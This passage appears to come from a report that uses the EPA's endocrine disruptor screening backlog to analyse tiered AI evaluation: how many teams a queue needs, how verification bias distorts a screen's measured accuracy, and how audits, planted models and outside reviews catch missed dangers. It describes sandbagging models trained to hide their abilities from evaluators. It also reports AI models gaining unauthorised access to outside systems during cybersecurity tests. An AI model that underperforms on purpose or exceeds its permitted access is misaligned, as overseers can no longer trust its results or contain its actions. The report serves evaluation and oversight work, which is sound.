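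No deadline forced a decision on Tier 2. The EPA points out that the statute requires it to "implement" the programme by 1999 but sets no date for finishing, so it regards the work as ongoing. That reading is defensible, but it means the programme can never be late. The 2001 settlement did set a deadline of the end of 2004 for the first Tier 2 tests, which the EPA also missed.

The programme also lacked useful measures of progress. From 2007 to 2009, one of its two official measures was a 1% cut in contract costs for each validation study. The programme met this target every year, twice by a wide margin, while falling further behind overall. A manager told the Inspector General that the measure was meaningless. The EPA drew up better measures in 2014 but kept no record of using them afterwards.

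In 2021 the programme had $7.5 million and about four full-time staff, but budget officials thought the money could support at least seven. One employee said that previous leaders had told staff to act as if the programme had been eliminated, although Congress was still funding it.

EPA (2024) largely accepts this account. It attributes the stall to a lack of fast, affordable methods, minimal support from leaders in "the last Administration" (President Trump's first), and repeated White House proposals to cut the whole budget. Hostile leadership prolonged the stall but didn't start it. When that administration took office in January 2017, the second list was already three and a half years old and the Tier 2 recommendations had been waiting for 18 months.

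The EPA disputes the finding that it made no meaningful progress. By 2021 it had cell-test data on estrogen and androgen activity for about 500 pesticide chemicals, and it had based risk assessments for more than 100 pesticides partly on hormone-related effects. Between 1999 and 2009 it regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of such effects, though none as a result of the EDSP. People were therefore better protected than the EDSP's results alone would indicate. But that protection came from the ordinary studies that pesticide makers must submit anyway, so these figures don't show that the tiered programme worked.

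### Replacing the screen with robots and a model

The replacement tests come from ToxCast, an EPA research programme, and Tox21, a larger federal programme that uses robots to test chemicals. Each automated test exposes cells or proteins to a chemical at many concentrations and records one kind of response.

In a single test of this sort, a chemical that kills the cells or glows can look as if it had affected a hormone receptor. The estrogen receptor model therefore combines 18 tests that measure different steps, including binding to the receptor, switching on genes and making cells multiply. A chemical that acts on the receptor should affect most of these steps, while false signals usually appear only in tests that use the same technology. The model turns the pattern of results into a score from 0 (inactive) to 1 (as active as the body's main natural estrogen).

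Browne and colleagues reported in 2015 that the model correctly classified 93% of 40 reference chemicals with well-established results in cell tests and 86% of 43 chemicals with good data from the rodent uterus test. The second figure matters more because the model is supposed to replace the uterus test, but with so few chemicals, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

Screening with the estrogen and androgen models is much faster. The EPA has used them on more than 1,800 chemicals, about 35 times as many as completed the original Tier 1.

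But the models cover only the receptors for estrogen and androgens. A chemical can also disrupt these hormones by changing how much of them the body makes, which is why the steroidogenesis and aromatase tests remain. The EPA is still developing fast tests for thyroid effects. In *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, warns that thyroid and other hormonal effects will get less attention until such tests exist, though it generally supports the EPA's plan given the agency's resources. Vertebrates have about 50 known hormones, and even the full programme covers only three hormone systems.

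The thyroid gap is worrying because neither model would have detected DCPA's thyroid effect on fetuses, the most serious hazard described here.

### The 2023 strategy and the second settlement

Farmworker and environmental groups sued the EPA in December 2022. Alianza Nacional de Campesinas' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) alleges that the agency missed its 1999 deadline and still had not tested all pesticides. The EPA's October 2023 strategy was partly a response to the lawsuit and to the Inspector General.

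The EPA decided to deal first with human health and conventional pesticides, leaving wildlife, antimicrobials and inert ingredients for later. It also stopped requiring Tier 1 when an adequate two-generation study of reproduction in rats already exists. The same study would be required in Tier 2 for estrogen and androgen effects, and makers of new conventional pesticides had been required to submit it since about 1998.

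For new pesticides, the EPA has replaced the tiers with a standard battery of tests, at least for these two hormone systems. This makes sense when the in-depth study will be done anyway, and it suggests that part of the original backlog was unnecessary. The EPA could have started by sorting chemicals by the data it already had, as its advisers proposed in 1998.

For older pesticides under review, the EPA sorted 403 cases by the data it had:

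| Group | Cases | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate reproductive study | 86 | Decide without more estrogen or androgen data |
| Group 1: model shows hormone activity | 30 | Demand data first |
| Group 2: no model score | 126 | Search for existing data, then demand more if necessary |
| Group 3: model shows no activity | 161 | Lowest priority |

The models now work as a screen should, flagging 30 of the 191 cases with scores (16%) at almost no extra cost. The EPA uses them only to rank pesticides, not to clear them, which is appropriate given the models' accuracy. But the queue is so long that ranking a pesticide low has much the same effect as clearing it.

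The EPA said it reached final human health decisions on all 52 chemicals from the first list in October 2023, 14 years after ordering the tests.

EPA (2025) reports that the lawsuit ended in a settlement on 12 December 2024, and that the agency had by then demanded data on 24 of the Group 1 chemicals. Another Group 1 chemical, acetochlor, had been removed from the list because the EPA already had an adequate study of it. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices* shows that manufacturers have four years to respond, so most results are due in autumn 2028. The models can score a chemical quickly, but the follow-up still takes years, so speeding up one tier mostly moves the backlog to the next.

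*EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), published by the Center for Food Safety, one of the plaintiffs, describes the settlement as a landmark. The settlement gives the EPA ten years to assess 86 pesticides, and that rate of fewer than nine a year looks less impressive.

Most of the remaining decisions now depend on the EPA's general review of older pesticides, which also has a backlog. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted about 150 final decisions out of 726, with the deadline less than six months away. The EPA has issued interim decisions on many of the others. It is still issuing some final decisions, and Aidala (2026) reports one on 28 September in *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*. Because the EPA wants each final decision to include a finding on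 hormones, a delay in either programme can hold up the other.

### How long the queue is

The waiting time for a chemical that joins the back of a queue is

waiting time = chemicals in the queue / chemicals completed per year

The United States had 1,315 registered pesticides in 2020, and the EDSP had screened 52 chemicals, which leaves 1,263. The answer depends on which completion rate one uses:

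| Completion rate | Chemicals per year | Wait at the back of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 52 between the 1996 law and 2015 | 2.7 | About 460 years |
| 52 between the first orders in 2009 and 2015 | 8.7 | About 145 years |
| 25 a year, as Congress asked | 25 | About 50 years |

The number of registered pesticides also rose from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, or by about 20 a year. At either of the first two rates, the queue would keep growing. At 25 a year, it would shrink by about five a year and take roughly 260 years to empty. Congress's target was far too low, and the EPA never came close to meeting it.

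These figures assume that every pesticide needs the full Tier 1, which is no longer true. The EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* allows a more current estimate. On 31 March 2026 it listed about 260 pesticides. The EPA had sufficient data on three, had exempted two and had reclassified one. It had demanded new data on a seventh, and the status of the others was blank. The EPA had therefore dealt with six pesticides in the 29 months since the strategy, or about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the rest would take about 100 years.

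That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The two groups had 287 cases in October 2023, so about 25 had already left the list, apparently mostly because the EPA found adequate data. Counting those too gives about 13 cases a year and a wait of 20 years. Work may also be under way on pesticides with blank entries. But even a 20-year wait would put the last decisions half a century after the law passed.

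### The same calculation for an AI evaluator

Suppose an independent evaluator covers six developers that each release eight model versions a year, or 48 in all. The automated screen can easily handle that many. It flags a quarter of them, so 12 a year need a deep study. Each study occupies one team for eight weeks, so a team can complete 6.5 a year.

With one team, the queue grows by 5.5 models a year. A model flagged at the end of the first year waits about 10 months for its study to begin, and one flagged at the end of the second year waits about 20 months, by which time its developer has probably replaced it.

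Two teams can complete 13 studies a year, which looks like enough for 12. But flagged models don't arrive at even intervals. When several come at once, the teams fall behind, and they have almost no spare time in which to catch up. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and studies of widely varying length, gives these average waits in the long run:

| Teams | Studies possible per year | Average wait before a study begins |
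|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | Grows without limit |
| 2 | 13 | Almost 11 months |
| 3 | 19.5 | Less than 3 weeks |

The programme depends on the third team, even though that team would be idle much of the time and a budget office would be tempted to cut it. More regular arrivals and study lengths would shorten the wait with two teams, but the evaluator doesn't control when developers release models.

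The cut-off matters just as much. If the screen flagged 28% of versions instead of 25%, two teams would have 13.4 studies to do each year and could never keep up. An evaluator should therefore choose the cut-off and the number of teams together, and recalculate both as models improve and the screen flags more of them.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators are unlikely to repeat the EPA's mistake of building a first tier that costs as much as a deep study, because their screens are already cheap and a benchmark takes hours or days. They could still gradually make the same mistake by adding more and more tasks, expert graders and human participants to the screen.

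AI developers can also validate a screen while using it. The EPA's scientific advisers recommended reviewing results from 50 to 100 chemicals and then dropping any tests that didn't work, but the EPA spent a decade on validation before it had any such results. An AI developer can run a provisional benchmark on every model from the start, but use it only to rank them. Once deep studies have confirmed that the benchmark rarely misses a dangerous model, the developer can start using it to clear models. Developers should also keep an old benchmark running until its replacement is ready.

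The lesson about measures applies almost unchanged to AI, except that queue length is a poor measure. A pesticide can stay on the market for decades, so it remains in the queue until somebody tests it, but AI models go out of use within months. If the evaluator with one team dropped every model its developer had replaced, the queue would stay short, but 5.5 of the 12 models flagged each year, or 46%, would never get a study. Better measures are the share of flagged models that get a result before release and the share that never get one.

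Quick replacement does help an evaluator that has fallen behind, which can test only the newest model in a family and usually clear the older ones on that result, as in the pooling approach described earlier. The EPA can't do this, since a safe new pesticide is no evidence that an old one is safe.

The EPA's program and AI testing differ most in legal power. The EPA could order companies to run tests and could take DCPA off the market when the results were bad. It was slow because it rarely used those powers. Most outside AI evaluators lack such powers and depend on developers for access, so they need to agree with developers in advance on the consequences of delay. The simplest arrangement is to keep a flagged model under the safeguards meant for a dangerous one until its study is finished. This gives the developer a reason to help pay for the third team.

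## Checking what the screen has missed

A developer that studies only flagged models in depth can't tell how many dangerous ones its screen has cleared. Suppose it screens 200 model versions, flags 20, and finds that 3 of those are dangerous. The screen caught every dangerous version the developer knows about, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%, but it would appear that high even if 50 of the 180 cleared versions were dangerous.

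The developer then picks 20 of the 180 cleared versions at random, gives them the same deep study, and finds 1 dangerous version. It studied every flagged version, 3 of which were dangerous, but only one in nine of the cleared versions, so the single miss in the sample represents about nine. The best estimate is therefore 12 dangerous versions in total and a sensitivity of 25%. Calculating sensitivity from only the four known dangerous versions would give 75%, because it would not account for the cleared versions left unstudied.

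Statisticians call this error *verification bias*. It also makes specificity look too low. Of the 36 safe versions that the developer studied, the screen had cleared 19, or 53%. Scaling up to the whole group gives about 171 cleared out of 188, or 91%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a similar example for a cancer scan. Correction lowers the scan's sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises its specificity from 58% to 91%, so a scan that seemed good at finding cancer is better at recognising healthy people.

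### The correction and its uncertainty

The usual correction comes from the statisticians Begg and Greenes. It assumes that the cleared versions nobody studied are dangerous as often as the cleared versions in the audit:

corrected sensitivity = (flagged × f) / (flagged × f + cleared × c)

Here f is the share of studied flagged versions that proved dangerous, and c is the same share for audited cleared versions. In the example, f is 3/20 and c is 1/20, which gives 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

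This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the one dangerous version that the audit found. If the audit had found none, the corrected sensitivity would have been 100%, and if it had found two, 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed versions runs from 1 to 42, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 7% to 75%. The uncorrected figure of 75% is at the top of that range.

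Larger studies have the same problem when they find few misses. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only a tenth had the definitive test. They calculated that it was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the test. They also reexamined a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case among the study's 435 participants would have lowered that figure to 70%.

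The correction also requires that nothing except the screen result influenced the choice of versions to audit. Suppose nine of the cleared versions are dangerous, all nine are among 30 that worry the staff, and the staff audit 20 of those 30. They will find about six, and the formula will then give an estimate of 54 misses instead of nine. Audits based on suspicion are a good way to find dangerous models, but the developer should exclude those audits from the estimate.

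Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the standard advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who screen negative. In the prostate cancer study they analysed, which did not do this, 220 men tested negative on all three screening tests and had no biopsy. Only one man with three negative results was biopsied, because software had spotted something on his scan. The Begg and Greenes method therefore has to estimate disease among the other 220 from his result alone.

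### What a clean audit rules out

If 20 random audits find nothing, up to about 14% of cleared versions could still be dangerous. At a danger rate of 14%, 20 audits in a row would come up clean about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Among 180 cleared versions, that would be about two dozen dangerous ones. In general, for n clean audits,

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level, which is useful when a miss would be very costly. At 99% confidence, the limit for 20 clean audits rises to 21%.

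For larger samples, the 95% limit is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the *rule of three*. Sixty clean audits bring the limit down to about 5%, and 300 to about 1%. In the earlier cost example, the developer could clear a model only if its chance of being dangerous was below about 0.33%. Showing this through audits alone would take about 900 clean audits, but the developer has only 180 cleared versions.

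Random audits are much better at revealing that a screen is bad than at confirming that it is good. If nine of the 180 cleared versions are dangerous, 20 audits have about a two in three chance of finding at least one. With 18 dangerous versions, the chance is about 90%. At $2 million per study, the audits would cost $40 million, as much as the studies of flagged versions. Finding one dangerous version would repay that expense if a miss costs $1 billion, as in the same example.

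A developer can learn more from the same audit budget by auditing more heavily near the cut-off, where most misses probably are. It might audit 15 of the 40 versions that scored just below the cut-off and 5 of the other 140, then apply the correction to each group separately. Each dangerous version found in the first group would represent about 2.7 dangerous versions, and each one found in the second would represent 28. The developer shouldn't skip the low scorers, because one of them could be sandbagging.

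Giving cleared models a cheaper, weaker version of the deep study makes the screen look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans that used a weaker check for some patients. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard test for blood clots. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A deep study that tends to miss the same models as the screen also makes the screen look better than it is.

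### Planted models

Testers can also put models with a known hidden ability into the queue and count how many the screen flags. They don't need a deep study of these models because they already know what is hidden. In the sandbagging experiment described earlier, Taylor and colleagues required each planted sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained its password. The people running the screen shouldn't know which models are planted, or they will try harder on those.

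The measured sensitivity depends heavily on how hard the planted models are to detect. Taylor and colleagues first ran a practice round with simple models, where reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked, though the evaluators missed one sandbagger. In the main round, the red team trained sandbaggers to imitate a real weaker model's answers, and the same methods failed. A screen could therefore show high or low sensitivity depending on which models a developer plants, so the developer should report how it made them.

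Sample size is a problem here too. A screen would have to catch 59 out of 59 planted models to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them. Running an automated screen on 59 extra models is practical, but copies of one base model with the same kind of password count for far fewer than 59 independent tests. Taylor and colleagues had ten planted and honest models across both rounds and declined to estimate detection rates from them. Missing planted models is strong evidence against a screen, but catching them all is weaker evidence for it, because real sandbaggers may hide their abilities better.

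### Repeating old screens

A developer can also rerun an old screen on a model that it cleared, using the best current tools and prompts. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, did this for a public benchmark of finding software flaws. With a set-up designed for finding such flaws, the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. A screen with a cut-off of 0.50 would have cleared the original results on both and flagged the later ones. Because these are top scores, some of the gain may come from a different model or more attempts rather than better tools. Glazunov and Brand thought language models still needed substantial progress before they could have much effect on real security research, so a high score on this benchmark didn't mean the models were dangerous.

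Reruns are cheap and mainly require the developer to keep the old model, the test and the original set-up. An old model can't have learned from answers that leaked after its training, although one with web access could look them up. The developer can use the difference between the original and rerun scores to set the safety margin for new models. But a rerun covers only the abilities that the old screen tested, and it reveals a miss only after the model has been in use for months.

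### Outside evaluators and a disputed clearance

Outside evaluators bring different methods and have less reason to hope for a clean result. But if they also test in tiers, they need to check what the early tiers miss, just as developers do. UK AISI describes a pilot scheme with three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, tailored elicitation with some red-teaming takes one to two weeks, and full red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift trial, takes several weeks. Worrying or surprising results in one tier trigger the next. UK AISI says that how well the lower tiers predict the higher ones, including whether they produce false negatives, is an open scientific question. It could start to answer this by randomly selecting a few models with unremarkable results for third-tier testing.

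An outside review can find that a developer cleared a model on inadequate evidence, even if the decision was correct. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The evaluation group METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence came partly from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

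The next report led to a more serious disagreement. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the closest thing to a published case of a cleared model proving more capable than its developer's assessment showed.

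Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which applies when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in its investigation.

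"Plausible" is well short of a confirmed miss. The dispute is also about how much AI speeds up a company's research, which is harder to measure than a test score. Outsiders can't settle it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

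Other outside reviews have had even less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It didn't veto or redact anything, but readers of such reviews can't know how many others were vetoed. Outside testers can also ask the developer to vouch for things they can't check themselves. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes giving OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its own results weren't misleading. This is useful and takes little effort, but it depends on the developer answering accurately.

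### Incident records after release

Medicine has the longest experience of looking for harms that earlier tests missed. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients and may require further studies. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they needed patients on other treatments for comparison.

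Voluntary reports help people notice new problems, but they are a poor way to measure how common a problem is because many cases go unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using them to calculate side-effect rates. When no reports arrive, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

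AI developers can check for missed problems more thoroughly than drug companies because they can store every conversation. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, but did not search them for such incidents until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company's next Risk Report raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

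Such searches depend on good records. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Although the original problem was a failure of safeguards rather than a screen underestimating a model, the search was itself a screen, and we can't tell how many transcripts it missed from the number it flagged.

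Surveillance is least useful for the worst harms, because few people attempt them. Suppose 20 people a year try to carry out a certain attack, and a dangerous model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The chance of a year without a successful attack is 82% if the model is safe and 36% if it is dangerous, so one such year cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by only a little more than half. Developers would learn more from records of failed attempts and near misses, but they usually can't collect these for open-weight models.

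### Judging a published assessment

Most published assessments omit some of the information readers need to judge whether the screen missed anything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. All three gave too little detail about elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that models' results often look strong, and that companies rarely explain why those results should count as evidence of safety.

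The frameworks behind the assessments were vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall. Several have since rewritten their frameworks.

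A reader of a new assessment should look for:

- Cut-offs that the developer set before running the tests, with a reason for each and an explanation of any later change.
- The elicitation effort, including the exact model version, tools, token limit, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. It helps to know how much the score rose when testers last increased the effort.
- The number of cleared systems that had a deep study, how the developer chose them, and how many proved dangerous. If the number is zero, the assessment has no direct evidence of the screen's sensitivity.
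- What outside reviewers saw, what the developer redacted, and whether it could have blocked publication.
- The date or the changes that will trigger a retest. A fixed date matters most for models that keep learning from their users. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that such a model can drift away from the version that passed without the developer ever releasing an update.
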